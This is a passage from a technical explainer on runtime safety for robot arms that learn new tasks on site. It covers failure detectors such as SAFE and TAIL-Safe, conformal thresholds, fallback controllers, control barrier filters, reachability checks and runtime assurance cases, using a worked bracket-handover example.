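Even a policy with a good record will sometimes fail, and the worker needs to know whether it is failing during this handover. A failure detector is a runtime monitor that estimates whether the policy is failing. When the detector raises an alarm, the robot can stop, switch to a fallback controller or ask for help.

In *SAFE*, Gu and colleagues (2025) built a failure detector for vision-language-action models. They note that these models succeed in 80 to 90 per cent of attempts at tasks they were trained on, but in only 30 to 60 per cent of attempts at new ones. Collecting failures and training a separate detector for every new task would be impractical, so the researchers looked for signs of failure common to different tasks.

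The internal state of a vision-language-action model can show when the robot is failing. Before it produces a movement, the model converts the camera images and the instruction into a long list of numbers. In one set of simulated tasks, these numbers fell in the same region whenever the robot was failing, even on different tasks. In one run, they entered that region after the robot dropped a pot.

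SAFE passes the numbers to a small network that calculates a failure score at each step. To train the network, people label each recorded run as a success or a failure, without marking when a run went wrong. Training raises the scores of failed runs and lowers those of successful ones. Training typically takes less than a minute, and the finished detector adds less than a millisecond to each step.

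The robot also needs a threshold above which the score triggers an alarm. Gu and colleagues set it by conformal prediction, a method that uses the ranking of past scores. In a simplified version, each run gets a single number, which is the highest score it reached. Suppose the team has 39 successful runs that it did not use for training, and will accept false alarms in 10 per cent of successful runs. It sorts the 39 numbers from smallest to largest and calculates which one to use:

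k = (39 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 36

The threshold is the 36th smallest score. If a new successful run is exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that every ordering of the 40 runs is equally likely, its score is equally likely to take any of the 40 places in the ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top four, so the probability of a false alarm is 4 in 40, or 10 per cent.

This works for any distribution of scores, but it requires enough successful runs. With only five, the next successful run has a one-in-six chance of getting the highest score, so no threshold based on the ranking can guarantee a false-alarm rate below 17 per cent. Guaranteeing a 1 per cent rate requires at least 99 runs. The 10 per cent figure is also an average over all the sets of 39 runs the team might have collected. For any particular set, the true rate is typically between 5 and 15 per cent.

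The threshold in SAFE varies over time because scores normally change during a successful run. *SAFECAST* (2026), which builds on SAFE to study failure detection when conditions shift, defines such a threshold as δₜ = μₜ + q, where μₜ is the average score of successful runs at time t and q is a margin that depends on the accepted false-alarm rate. The detector raises an alarm if the score exceeds δₜ at any point in the run.

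### Why the threshold does not limit missed failures

The calibration uses only successful runs, so it does not limit how many failures go undetected. For example, a detector that gave every run a random score could still be calibrated to raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of successful runs. It would also raise an alarm in only 10 per cent of failed runs and miss the other 90 per cent.

A team could bound missed failures by ranking the scores of failed runs instead. With 39 failed runs, a threshold at the fourth smallest score would miss a new failure with a probability of at most 10 per cent, again assuming exchangeability. But this threshold would not limit false alarms, and the team would need 39 failures that resemble future ones. For a handover with a sharp bracket, most would have to come from a simulator or tests with a dummy hand. Zhou and colleagues cite camera-based failure predictors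 that bound both kinds of error for defined outcomes.

When failures are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose the robot fails at 10 of 1,000 handovers and the detector catches 6 of those failures. At a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, it also interrupts 99 of the 990 successful handovers. Only about one alarm in 18 is genuine, so the worker may stop taking the alarms seriously.

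The detector also depends on what people label as a success. If a handover cuts the worker's palm but she still receives the bracket, the run is labeled "success". Training then lowers the detector's score for similar runs, and calibration counts this run as normal. A detector that fits these labels better is therefore less likely to raise an alarm about such a cut.

### SAFE on a real arm

Gu and colleagues tested SAFE in simulation with several vision-language-action models, and then with one model on a real Franka arm. The real experiments covered 13 tasks, including closing a drawer, unfolding a cloth and putting a knife on a plate. For each task, they collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs. They trained the detector on ten of the tasks and tested it on the other three, which it had not seen. They repeated this with five random splits.

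SAFE reports performance as ROC-AUC, the probability, in per cent, that a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one. Random guessing gives 50. On the real arm, the better of SAFE's two versions scored 86.8 on seen tasks but only 64.2 on unseen ones, where the best competing method reached 60.3. A newly taught task is by definition unseen, and 64.2 is closer to guessing than to reliable detection.

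The same version scored higher in simulation, averaging 78.0 on unseen tasks across the simulated benchmarks. Gu and colleagues suggest that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures did not share a pattern in the model's internal numbers. This is a second reason for caution about simulation, since a simulator may reproduce a policy's success rate reasonably well and still overstate how well the detector works.

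On unseen tasks, SAFE also exceeded its guaranteed false-alarm rate in three of the five benchmarks. The likely cause is that Gu and colleagues calibrated the threshold on tasks the detector had seen, so the new runs were not exchangeable with the old ones. They acknowledge this, but keep the method as a principled way to choose a threshold that changes over time. For a newly taught task, the rate is better treated as a target than as a guarantee, unless the team recalibrates with successful runs of that task.

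In simulation, the alarms often came early. With one model, the detector predicted 40 per cent of the failures after the first step, which suggests that some starting positions were already unpromising. In the examples from the real arm, the alarm came only after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper. That is soon enough to stop the robot from carrying on with an empty gripper, but too late to protect a worker whose foot is under the bracket. A score for the whole run still counts such an alarm as correct. *FailureSpot* (2026), which uses the same kind of threshold, also scores detectors at each moment of a run, which better reflects whether an alarm would come in time to protect the worker.

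### Predicting and correcting failures with TAIL-Safe

Ahmed and Begum's TAIL-Safe monitor both checks and corrects the robot's actions. At each step, it calculates three scores: how visible the object is to the camera, how closely the view resembles the demonstrations, and how close the gripper is to a good grasp. A small network combines them into one score, h, which is positive when the task still looks achievable. The network changes the weight of each score as the task proceeds, because the gripper unavoidably blocks the camera's view when it closes on an object.

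A good score now doesn't rule out trouble later. A second network therefore estimates Q, the lowest score the robot will meet if it takes the proposed action and then continues with its policy:

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = min[h(sₜ, aₜ), γ Q(sₜ₊₁, π(sₜ₊₁))]

Here sₜ is the state at time t, aₜ the proposed action and π the policy. The factor γ is 0.99 and gives slightly less weight to later steps. If the scores at successive steps are 0.4, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.5, their average is 0.275, but Q is about −0.1. TAIL-Safe allows an action if Q is zero or more. Otherwise, it adjusts the action in small steps in the direction that raises Q fastest, and stops after ten attempts if Q is still negative.

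Ahmed and Begum trained both networks on runs from the digital twin. Once they had 45 demonstrations of a task, it took about three hours to build the twin, run the simulated attempts and train the Q network. A factory could fit those three hours between teaching the robot a task and first putting it to work, at least for a job that will last for weeks.

On the real arm, TAIL-Safe raised the success rate from 25 to 100 per cent for picking a particular sweet out of a cluttered workspace, and from 20 to 100 per cent for moving an object to a bowl. With 50 runs of each task, these improvements are far too large to be due to chance. However, 50 runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 5.8 per cent for each task. The results also apply only to objects within 5 centimetres and 30 degrees of their demonstrated positions. Ahmed and Begum warn that the estimates of Q become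 unreliable beyond that range.

For comparison, they also trained five versions of the same policy and treated disagreement between them as a sign of trouble. This scored 52.5 on the scale used for SAFE, barely better than guessing, because the five versions tended to agree on the same wrong action. Agreement between versions of a policy is therefore poor evidence that the policy is competent.

Some of TAIL-Safe's detection figures are hard to rely on. The network that combines the three scores classified 99.3 per cent of 270 runs correctly, but its training set also had 270 runs, with the same split of 152 safe and 118 unsafe. If these are the same runs, the figure is weak evidence of how well the network would classify new ones. The paper also gives two different warning times before a failure, 410 milliseconds in the main text and 23 in the appendix. The example arm needs 400 milliseconds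 to react and stop, so the first would be just enough and the second far too short.

TAIL-Safe's three scores concern only the object and the gripper, not a person. "Safe" in its name means the robot is likely to complete the task as it learned it. An arm that kept the bracket in view and gripped it well could score highly throughout the handover even if it presented the bracket sharp end first.

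## Stopping unsafe motion while the robot learns and works

Engineers can let a simpler component overrule a learned policy, which limits what the policy does without requiring them to understand its weights. TAIL-Safe works this way, but its limits concern the object and the gripper. Protecting the worker requires limits on her distance from the arm, the arm's speed or the force of a contact. The table shows three mechanisms that can enforce such limits during motion.

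| Mechanism | What it needs to know | When it intervenes | What the robot then does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback controller | The robot's state, and the states from which the fallback can keep it safe | The next learned action would leave those states | Follows the fallback controller | The fallback can't recover from a state that engineers thought recoverable |
| Control barrier filter | The margin to a limit, and how each action changes it | The learned action would use up the margin too fast | Performs the nearest permitted action | No permitted action exists |
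| Reachability check | The arm's planned path, and every place a person could reach before it stops | The arm and the person could meet before it stops | Performs the last stop that passed the check | The person moves faster than assumed, or the sensors miss her |

### Switching to a fallback controller

A fallback controller is a simple controller that engineers have verified separately from the learned policy. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, the untrusted controller normally runs the machine, and a switch transfers control to the fallback when the machine nears an unsafe state. For a robot arm, the fallback might only brake the arm along its current path.

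Deciding when to switch from the learned policy is the hard part. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows that the switch can come too late if it happens only when a short simulation of the policy ends in a collision. By then, inertia and delays may already have made the collision unavoidable.

Suppose the software looks 0.3 seconds ahead while the example arm carries a bracket towards the steel bin at 0.8 metres per second. It predicts the collision when the arm is 24 centimetres from the bin. With the original bracket, the arm needs 20 centimetres to react and brake, so it stops in time. With the heavier bracket, it needs 28 centimetres and hits the bin at about 0.36 metres per second. A longer lookahead would prevent the collision with this load, but Miller and colleagues point out that no fixed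 lookahead is long enough for every system, because the point of no return can always come earlier.

A reliable switch uses a recoverable set, R. No state in R is unsafe, and from every state in R the fallback leads to another state in R. Write D(q, U) for the state that follows q if the untrusted policy acts. The rule is then:

Use the learned policy in state q only if D(q, U) is in R. Otherwise, use the fallback.

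A robot that starts in R can never leave it. Each step of the learned policy ends in R because of the rule, and each step of the fallback ends in R because of how R is defined. For the arm approaching the bin at speed v, R contains the states in which the remaining distance x is long enough to stop:

x ≥ v t_r + v² / 2a

Here t_r is the reaction time and a is the deceleration. A heavier part reduces a, so states that were recoverable with the old load may no longer be.

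Miller and colleagues prove that switching at the edge of R is safe, but they also show that it can rule out harmless uses of the learned policy. For example, the learned policy might swing safely round the bin where the fallback could only brake in a straight line, but the switch would still stop it.

For many machines, R is hard to compute. Miller and colleagues simulated cars and aircraft that had to follow a leader without hitting it, and derived R exactly only for cars on a straight road. In the other scenarios, their two lookahead switches used the set of safe states instead, and both sometimes broke the safety limits. A neural network they trained to switch controllers caused no violations, and often let the untrusted controller run more than 50 per cent longer. The theorem behind this network guarantees that the best possible switching policy is safe, but training doesn't prove that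 the network has found that policy. The evidence for the network's safety therefore comes from tests, and a new task would need new ones.

### Adjusting the action with a control barrier filter

A safety filter changes or blocks an action before it can break a safety limit. The control barrier filter changes the learned action as little as it can. Engineers first choose a function h of the robot's state that is positive inside the limit and zero at the limit. For the bracket, h could be the distance between the arm and the worker, minus a minimum distance. When the learned policy proposes an action u_L, the filter chooses the action u that solves this problem:

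minimise |u − u_L|² subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and the constant γ sets how quickly the margin may shrink. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large but must shrink more slowly as the arm nears the limit. If the condition holds throughout, h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt). The right-hand side never reaches zero, so the arm never crosses the limit.

Suppose the worker is standing still, the arm is 0.3 metres beyond the minimum distance, and γ is 2 per second. The margin may shrink by at most 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 metres per second. The learned policy's command would move the arm toward her at 0.8 metres per second, so the filter reduces the speed to 0.6. If the arm keeps approaching as fast as the filter allows, after one second it has 4 centimetres of margin left and may approach at only 0.08 metres per second.

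The result is very different if she walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second. With v_r as the arm's speed towards her, the condition becomes:

v_r + 1.6 ≤ 0.6, so v_r ≤ −1.0

The arm would have to retreat at 1.0 metre per second, which may be impossible. Even if its motors can reach that speed, it first has to stop moving forwards. If it accelerates backwards at the same rate as it brakes, going from 0.8 metres per second forwards to 1.0 backwards takes almost 0.7 seconds, and she covers more than a metre in that time.

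Distance alone is therefore a poor choice of h near someone who may move. A valid h must leave the robot at least one permitted action in every state where h is zero or more, much as a recoverable set must always leave the fallback a way to stay safe. One solution is to use the required separation distance as the minimum, so that braking is always enough. This guarantees that the arm will be still when the person reaches it, though no filter can keep the person from walking into a stationary arm.

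The choice of γ depends on how hard the arm can brake. To follow the rule at speed v, the arm has to decelerate at γv. At 0.8 metres per second and γ = 3, that is 2.4 metres per second squared. The arm can manage 2.67 with the original bracket but only 1.6 with the heavier one, so a filter that worked for the first task would require more braking than the arm can deliver in the second. A γ of 2 would be just feasible with the heavier bracket if the arm reacted instantly.

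Limits can also conflict. Suppose the arm has to retreat from the worker at 1.0 metre per second, but it is only 0.1 metres outside the minimum distance from the bin behind it. With γ = 2, the filter allows the arm to approach the bin at no more than 0.2 metres per second. No speed satisfies both limits, so the designer has to decide beforehand what the arm should do.

Software can construct some barrier functions automatically. The survey *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that uses only affine functions, which are linear apart from a constant. These are easy to compute but have to be overly cautious to be safe. Miller and colleagues note that barrier functions are hard to construct when nobody knows the unsafe regions in advance, as often happens when a robot has just learned a task.

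### Checking that the arm can still stop

Reachability analysis calculates every position that a machine or a person could occupy within a given time. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, used it to protect a person working beside a simulated six-jointed arm. The learned policy chooses a new target for the joints at a low rate, such as 5 times a second, while the safety check runs much faster, for example 250 times a second. At that rate, each check has 4 milliseconds. It works as follows:

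1. The software plans one short step towards the target, followed by a complete stop along the same path.
2. It encloses the space that each part of the arm would sweep in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends.
3. It draws further capsules around every place the person's body could reach before the arm stops, assuming that no human joint moves faster than 2 metres per second.
4. If no arm capsule overlaps a human one, the arm takes the step and the software stores the new stop. If any overlap, the arm performs the stop that it stored earlier.

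The arm starts at rest and takes a step only if there is a verified stop from the end of that step, so it always has a verified stop available. While the arm brakes, the software keeps planning and resumes the task as soon as a new step passes verification, so the arm doesn't have to come to a standstill each time.

Suppose the worker's hand is 0.9 metres away when the policy moves the bracket towards her at 0.8 metres per second. Her hand could travel 0.8 metres while the arm reacts and stops, and the arm would travel another 0.2 metres, so the capsules overlap and the arm brakes. If the bracket were moving away from her, 0.9 metres could be enough. Checking the actual path can therefore interrupt the work less often than enforcing a fixed distance. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, arms with this kind of check can keep working when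 a person is only about 0.2 metres away, if sensors measure the person's pose continuously.

Thumm and Althoff save computing time by using capsules, which make the overlap test fast, and by planning a path once for each target instead of at every check. To brake, the software changes only the arm's speed along that path. A strict limit on computing time matters here. Könighofer and colleagues describe another method, which analyses a robot's next few steps while it works. It has no upper limit on computing time, so they consider it suitable only where the robot can wait for the answer without causing harm.

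In the experiments, the simulated person followed recorded human movements. Thumm and Althoff report that the check improved learning significantly because it prevented collisions that would have ended training runs early. These results support the method's usefulness for learning, but the safety claim depends on the proof, which assumes, among other things, that the arm follows the planned motion exactly. The planned stop also uses the hardest braking that the manufacturer allows, so if a heavy bracket lengthens the stop from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, the arm moves through space that the software never checked.

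### Writing limits for a new task on site

Many new tasks can keep the same rules with new numbers. Once the robot has timed a stop with the new load, it can recalculate its recoverable set, its γ or its planned stop. A part with a new kind of hazard needs a new rule, or at least a rule that applies only while the robot handles that part.

Mallozzi, Castellano and colleagues, in *A Runtime Monitoring Framework to Enforce Invariants on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, present a system called WiseML that stores such rules in a short text file. Each entry names a context, a condition and one of four patterns: the condition never holds, it always holds, one event must come before another, or one event must eventually follow another. A supervising component switches each monitor on when its context applies. For the bracket, the context C could be "the gripper holds a part with an exposed edge",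 and the condition A "the arm is moving within 31 centimetres of a hand". With G for "always", the rule is:

C ⇒ G ¬A

This arrangement would suit a factory that often changes parts. Engineers could write and test the rule once, and the pre-execution gate would only have to record which parts have exposed edges. In WiseML itself, people wrote all the rules at design time.

Switching rules by context has the same weakness as Bloomfield and Rushby's separate guards, because safety depends on recognising the part correctly. It would be safer to leave the strict rule on by default and switch it off only when a barcode or a person confirms that the part is blunt.

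A worker could also add limits by speaking, without knowing how to program. If she says "stay away from the bin", software could locate the bin in the camera image and create a distance function for it. However, the software might choose the wrong object, and the new limit might leave the arm with no permitted action.

A new limit can also cause sudden motion if the arm is already past it when she speaks. If the arm is 0.1 metres past the limit, h is −0.1, and with γ = 2 the filter requires dh/dt ≥ 0.2. It immediately drives the arm away from the bin at 0.2 metres per second or more, perhaps towards her. A careful design would therefore stop the arm first and check the new limit together with the existing ones. It would also let spoken instructions add limits but not remove them, because a misheard addition usually just slows the work, whereas a misheard removal could result in someone losing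 a finger.

### Protecting people while the robot explores

In reinforcement learning, penalties in the reward function can make the finished policy safer, but Könighofer and colleagues explain that these penalties don't make the training safe.

A shield is a component that restricts the learner to safe actions, either by removing dangerous options before the learner chooses or by replacing a dangerous choice afterwards. Software can build one using the game method that Rushby proposed for controllers, keeping every action after which the robot can still avoid a violation indefinitely. This requires a model of everything in the surroundings that matters for safety. Computing and storing the safe actions for every possible state is impractical for a large workplace, and impossible if the surroundings change or are partly unknown.

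Könighofer and colleagues also describe a method for cases where the model covers only part of the robot's surroundings. Inside the modelled part, a verified monitor filters the learner's actions. When the robot is outside it, the learning process steers the robot back towards states that the model covers. This makes accidents less likely but does not guarantee safety while the robot is outside the modelled part.

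Mallozzi and colleagues tested WiseML on software agents learning to move through 150 randomly generated grid worlds. They ran each world ten times with the monitors and ten times without. The monitors blocked every attempted violation, and the agents learned up to 55 per cent faster because WiseML penalised each attempt without letting it happen. These results show that the rules worked as written. They are weaker evidence of safety for a robot arm, because an arm has momentum and blocking its next move won't always prevent an accident.

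The human guidance that Eder and colleagues suggested could prevent many pointless and dangerous attempts, but it can't replace a shield. The worker could direct the arm to the tray, for instance, so that it would only explore ways of setting the bracket down there. But even an action aimed at the tray could be too fast. And in the study behind the suggestion, the learning algorithm chose actions at random whenever it had no guidance, so the arm would go back to random actions if she turned to speak to a colleague.

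A person can also watch the robot and block dangerous actions. Mallozzi and colleagues describe earlier work in which a network learned from a person's interventions and then took over the blocking. They chose hand-written rules for WiseML because a learned blocker, though it may recognise more kinds of danger, gives less assurance that it will block a particular one. Human supervisors are also slow. If a supervisor takes half a second to press the stop button, the example arm travels 40 centimetres before it receives the signal.

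### The Runtime Learning Machine

*Runtime Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2025) combines a fallback controller with learning on a real robot. Sha, who described Simplex, is a coauthor. The system has a learner (the "student"), a verified fallback (the "teacher"), and a coordinator that switches between them.

The designers give the robot two nested sets of limits. The outer one is the safety set, which the robot must never leave. The inner one is an envelope defined by:

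sᵀPs ≤ 1

The numbers in s describe how far the robot is from its intended state, for example in speed and height, and the matrix P determines how much each deviation counts. The coordinator switches control to the fallback as soon as the robot crosses the inner boundary, when the robot can still recover before reaching the outer one.

A conventional Simplex fallback is fixed, so it can fail when the ground or the load differs from its model. The Runtime Learning Machine recalculates its fallback each time the coordinator switches to it. It updates a simplified physical model from the latest sensor readings, then computes a control rule that steers the robot towards a point inside the envelope. After a set number of steps, the learner takes over again. The system also stores the fallback's corrections in place of the learner's unsafe actions, so later training uses the safer actions.

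The recalculation takes 0.01 to 0.04 seconds, which Cao and colleagues treat as negligible. That may be reasonable for a robot that walks slowly. But if the example arm and a person approached each other at a combined 2.4 metres per second, the gap would shrink by almost 10 centimetres in 0.04 seconds, and the separation distance would have to allow for that movement.

Cao and colleagues first tested the system on a simulated cart that balances a pole. After a few rounds of training, they switched off the fallback to see what the learner had picked up. By the fifth round, the learner kept the cart and pole within the safety limits from ten random starting positions. This test is useful because a learner trained with a fallback might come to depend on it.

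They then used a four-legged Unitree A1 robot that had trained in simulation at 0.6 metres per second but had to walk at 0.35 metres per second in reality. It had to stay within 0.3 metres per second of the commanded speed and within 15 centimetres of the commanded height. Learning on the real robot took 20 episodes of 15 seconds, or five minutes. In further trials, the researchers disturbed the robot's commands, dropped a load of about 1.8 kilograms on its back, kicked it and pushed it sideways.

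Cao and colleagues report that the robot stayed within its limits, while a policy trained only in simulation did not. They support this with graphs and videos but give no failure rate for the physical trials. Their mathematical guarantee assumes that the sensors, computer and mechanical parts work, and that the error in the physical model stays within a bound. The limits cover only the robot's speed and height, so they would not protect the person who kicked it.

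### Learning on a robot's own computer

*Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments* (Cai, Mao and Lebiere, 2026) presents CogRun, a successor to the Runtime Learning Machine designed for places without a reliable wireless connection. Cai and Mao also worked on the earlier system. CogRun does all its sensing, learning and control on a small onboard computer. The learner acts 20 times a second on the graphics processor, and the fallback acts 200 times a second on the main processor, so heavy learning doesn't delay the fallback.

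For a four-legged robot in a forest, the fallback takes over if an obstacle is closer than 1.2 metres, or if the body's height falls below 15 centimetres or rises above 45. This rule switches only after the robot has left its safe set, so the limits must leave a margin before actual harm. At 1.2 metres from a tree, the robot still has room to turn or stop.

CogRun also adjusts the learner's actions before the fallback has to step in. It mixes the learner's proposal, a_new, with an average of actions that the fallback took in similar situations, a_past:

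a = (1 − η) a_new + η a_past

The weight η given to past safe actions is 0 when the robot is in its intended state and rises to 1 as it approaches its limits. But averaging past actions can cause a collision. If the fallback once passed a tree on the left and once on the right, the average of the two actions steers the robot into the tree. The separate fallback is therefore still necessary.

Cai and colleagues compared CogRun with three other systems that pair a learner with a fallback: the Runtime Learning Machine, the related Real-DRL, and model predictive shielding. With each system, the robot made 20 consecutive trips along a stony forest path while learning to turn camera images into movement. A "dead zone" is a place the robot can enter but cannot cross safely.

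| System | Lost balance | Collided | Entered a dead zone | Completed the trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogRun | 0 | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| Real-DRL | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Model predictive shielding | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Runtime Learning Machine | 6 | 3 | 0 | 11 |

(The paper prints the last figure as 118 out of 20, but the other columns imply 11.)

The difference between zero and nine falls or collisions in 20 trips is too large to attribute to chance. The Runtime Learning Machine is supposed to provide "lifetime safety", so the result also shows how much a guarantee depends on its assumptions. The cause is less clear. CogRun's fallback includes a route planner that avoids obstacles, while the Runtime Learning Machine's published fallback controls only speed and posture. In a separate simulation, Cai and colleagues varied CogRun's learning method but not its fallback, so their results don't show how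 much the learning method and the fallback each contributed.

Even if the 20 trips had been independent and alike, a clean record would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent. The trips were neither independent nor alike, because the robot was learning from one to the next. The obstacles were trees and stones, which don't move towards the robot as a person might. CogRun is good evidence that a small onboard computer can run a learner and a fast fallback at once, but not that the combination keeps people safe when they work beside a robot arm.

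### When the sensors are wrong about people

All these mechanisms rely on information about where people are. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* assumes known limits on the error and delay in measuring a person's pose, so the software can allow for both. For example, if the error is up to 5 centimetres and the delay is 0.1 seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second moves 16 centimetres during the delay, so the software has to extend the space around each part of the body by 21 centimetres.

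That covers an imprecise measurement, but not a missed person. If a shelf hides the worker's colleague from the camera, the software draws no capsules for him and approves full speed. A designer could treat all hidden space as possibly occupied, but the arm would then be slow in a cluttered workplace. Thumm and Althoff say their check also works with a light curtain, a row of beams that detects when someone crosses it. The curtain doesn't have to recognise anyone, but it doesn't show where the person's hands are, so the arm has to keep a larger distance.

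The recognition network's own confidence is a poor substitute for a known error limit. Könighofer and colleagues write that estimates of a network's uncertainty are still unreliable, and that an unfamiliar input can produce an answer with little apparent uncertainty. For example, the network's output might show high confidence that a worker in a reflective apron is not a person.

### When stopping is dangerous

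Thumm and Althoff's proof treats a stationary arm as safe, but for some machines it also matters where they stop. *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (2021) describes a simulated car whose backup action, braking, sometimes left it stopped in the middle of an intersection. The researchers added a "no-stop zone" to keep the backup action from ending there. The car avoided unsafe runs with either backup action, but only the new one kept it from blocking the intersection. The researchers tuned the shield to simulated drivers and say that real use would need more cautious settings.

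The same idea could help the example arm. Suppose it has to pass through a 0.4-metre gap between the worker's usual position and the steel bin, where a stop could trap her forearm. At 0.8 metres per second, the crossing takes half a second. If her hand can move at 2 metres per second, the arm has to wait outside until her hand is at least a metre from the gap. The check now has to cover the whole crossing instead of a single short step, so the arm will wait more often.

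If the arm has already trapped someone, stopping it leaves them trapped. The check in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* limits the impact during the first half second of contact, and needs a separate reaction to relieve the pressure after that. A walking robot may fall if its controller stops its legs, so its fallback has to keep it balanced. The Runtime Learning Machine therefore uses an active controller instead of a brake.

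### Tasks that require contact

A check that forbids all contact with a moving arm would prevent a worker from guiding the arm by hand or carrying a panel with it. Stopping the arm at the first touch is not enough to make such work safe. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* cites experiments in which stopping on contact helped limit sustained pressure but came too late to significantly reduce the first peak of force.

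The framework, which Thumm and Althoff developed with three colleagues, therefore checks the energy of a possible contact before it happens. As in their earlier method, the software plans a short step followed by a safe manoeuvre, then checks whether the arm and the person could touch. If they could, it determines whether the arm might trap the body part or leave the person free to move. It then compares the arm's kinetic energy with an injury threshold for that body part, type of contact and surface shape. If the energy is too high, the arm performs the last safe manoeuvre that passed this check.

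Slowing down is effective because kinetic energy depends on the square of the speed. With an effective mass of 9.2 kilograms, the example arm has 2.9 joules at 0.8 metres per second and 0.7 joules at half that speed. However, an arm that assumed that every contact would trap a body part would be much slower than necessary. In an earlier study of sharp shapes, serious skin injuries occurred at impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher when the body part was free to move than when something held it in place.

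The researchers report that contact energies stayed below the injury thresholds in their experiments, and that the arm performed significantly better than with earlier safe methods. For a newly learned task, the thresholds have to match the part in the gripper as well as the arm. If the software uses the values for the arm's smooth casing while the arm holds the bracket, it will allow speeds at which the steel edge can cut. A limit on the arm's energy also doesn't cover a bracket that falls out of the gripper.

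People also react to how the arm moves. Eder and colleagues note that someone receiving an object may take a slow movement as a warning to be careful, or as reluctance to let go. A filter might slow the arm because someone else is walking behind the worker. She can't see the reason, so she may pull on the bracket to hurry the handover, with her fingers close to the edge.

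## Keeping the safety argument up to date

A gate, a distance calculation, a series of trials and a safety filter each produce a result, but no single result shows that the bracket handover is acceptably safe. The results also depend on one another. The distance calculation uses the arm's stopping time, so it is wrong if the bracket is heavier than the weight used by the checker. A 1 per cent failure rate may be tolerable with a cover on the steel edge, but not without one. Someone has to combine the results into one argument and keep it correct as the robot keeps learning.

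### Combining the results

The handover is acceptably safe if the six claims set out earlier are all true. Doubts about the claims add up, so an assessor who is 95 per cent confident in each one may be only 70 per cent confident that all six are true.

Rushby distinguishes the probability of harm from confidence in the work behind that figure. Many standards mix the two and require more evidence for more critical systems. Rushby cites a study of aircraft software that found no discernible difference in anomaly rates between the most critical code and code one level down, although the most critical code requires more testing.

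Rushby prefers arguments with several "legs", which are different kinds of evidence for the same claim. For the bracket, one leg could be a proof that the safety filter keeps the arm still while a hand is within 31 centimetres. Another could be trials with a dummy hand that produced no failures. But if both legs rely on the same camera to locate the hand, one camera fault can defeat both.

Clean trials can also be misleading. Rushby explains that, with some starting beliefs, further failure-free tests should lower an assessor's confidence in the test equipment instead of raising confidence in the system. For example, if the dummy hand has not registered any hard contact in 3,000 handovers, its sensors may not be working. This anomaly disappears when one leg of the argument supports an unconditional claim, for example by proving that something can never happen.

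### An assurance case with slots

Engineers can write most of the argument before anyone teaches the arm to handle brackets, and leave slots for the facts they don't yet have. Each slot has a rule about what may fill it. The table shows a short case for the claim "the arm is acceptably safe while it hands covered 1.2-kilogram brackets to a trained worker at this workstation".

| Claim | Settled at design time | Checked on site | Left to a person |
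|---|---|---|---|
| The robot and the checker have identified the task correctly | The gate accepts only parts listed in a database | The barcode and the measured weight match the same part | The worker confirms a summary of the lesson, including which end comes first |
| The checker knows the hazards | Rules for sharp, hot and heavy parts | The database lists a sharp edge, so the rule for sharp parts applies | The worker confirms that the cover is on, and a safety engineer deals with any hazard that has no rule |
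| Motion and contact stay within limits | The distance formula, the contact limits and the safety filter's proof | A timed stop takes 0.3 seconds, so the distance is 0.99 metres | An engineer steps in if a value fails |
| The policy is competent | The highest acceptable failure rate, here 1 per cent | 299 trials with a dummy hand and no failures | An engineer confirms that the trials covered the expected conditions |
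| Earlier tasks and protective functions still work | A list of retests | The checksums match, and the box-moving task passes its retest | An engineer steps in if a test fails |
| The assumptions hold | A list of assumptions, with a monitor for each one that a sensor can observe | Nobody approaches faster than 1.6 metres per second | A supervisor confirms the worker's training |

People also have to decide at design time whether the six claims support the top claim. On site, the software only fills slots and applies each slot's rules. It approves the task if every slot has a valid entry, defers it if a slot is empty, and rejects it if an entry breaks a rule.

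With the heavier bracket, the stored distance of 0.99 metres is too short to support the third claim. If the engineers have prepared another version of that part of the argument, in which the arm slows to 0.54 metres per second, the software can switch to it without generating a new argument.

Entries made by people are the hardest to verify. For example, a worker who has confirmed the cover fifty times may confirm it the next time without looking.

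### How much of the argument to move to runtime

*Safety Assurance of Open Adaptive Systems* (Trapp and Schneider, 2014) describes four stages of safety work that engineers could move to runtime. Each row of the table also requires the abilities in the rows above it.

| What moves to runtime | What the robot can do by itself | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates | Choose among guarantees that people approved beforehand | Slow down because the bracket is heavy |
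| Safety cases | Check whether evidence is still valid, repeat a planned test or adapt the argument | Time a new stop after the load changes |
| Verification | Write new tests or change the pass criteria | Design trials for a left-handed worker |
| Hazard analysis | Identify new hazards and set new safety goals | Recognise that an open tin of solvent gives off fumes |

Trapp and Schneider expect safety authorities to accept runtime certificates most readily and automated hazard analysis least. They call this a qualitative estimate, because nobody had practical experience to draw on. SafeGate already attempts part of automated hazard analysis, but language models produce incomplete hazard lists, so the authorities would probably be right to hesitate.

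One recommendation is to combine methods, using the demanding ones only for the parts of a system that change most. Each part would still provide a simple certificate to the rest of the system. For example, a robot arm's brakes might need only a certificate, while its learned grasping policy would also need a safety case that the robot could update.

The same two researchers developed a method for the first row. Schneider and Trapp call it conditional safety certification. Experts examine the safety argument at design time and issue a certificate with several guarantees, each of which applies only under stated conditions. Some conditions are demands on other equipment. Others are "runtime evidence", which can be any on-site check with a yes-or-no answer. A certificate for the bracket could contain three guarantees, ranked from best to worst:

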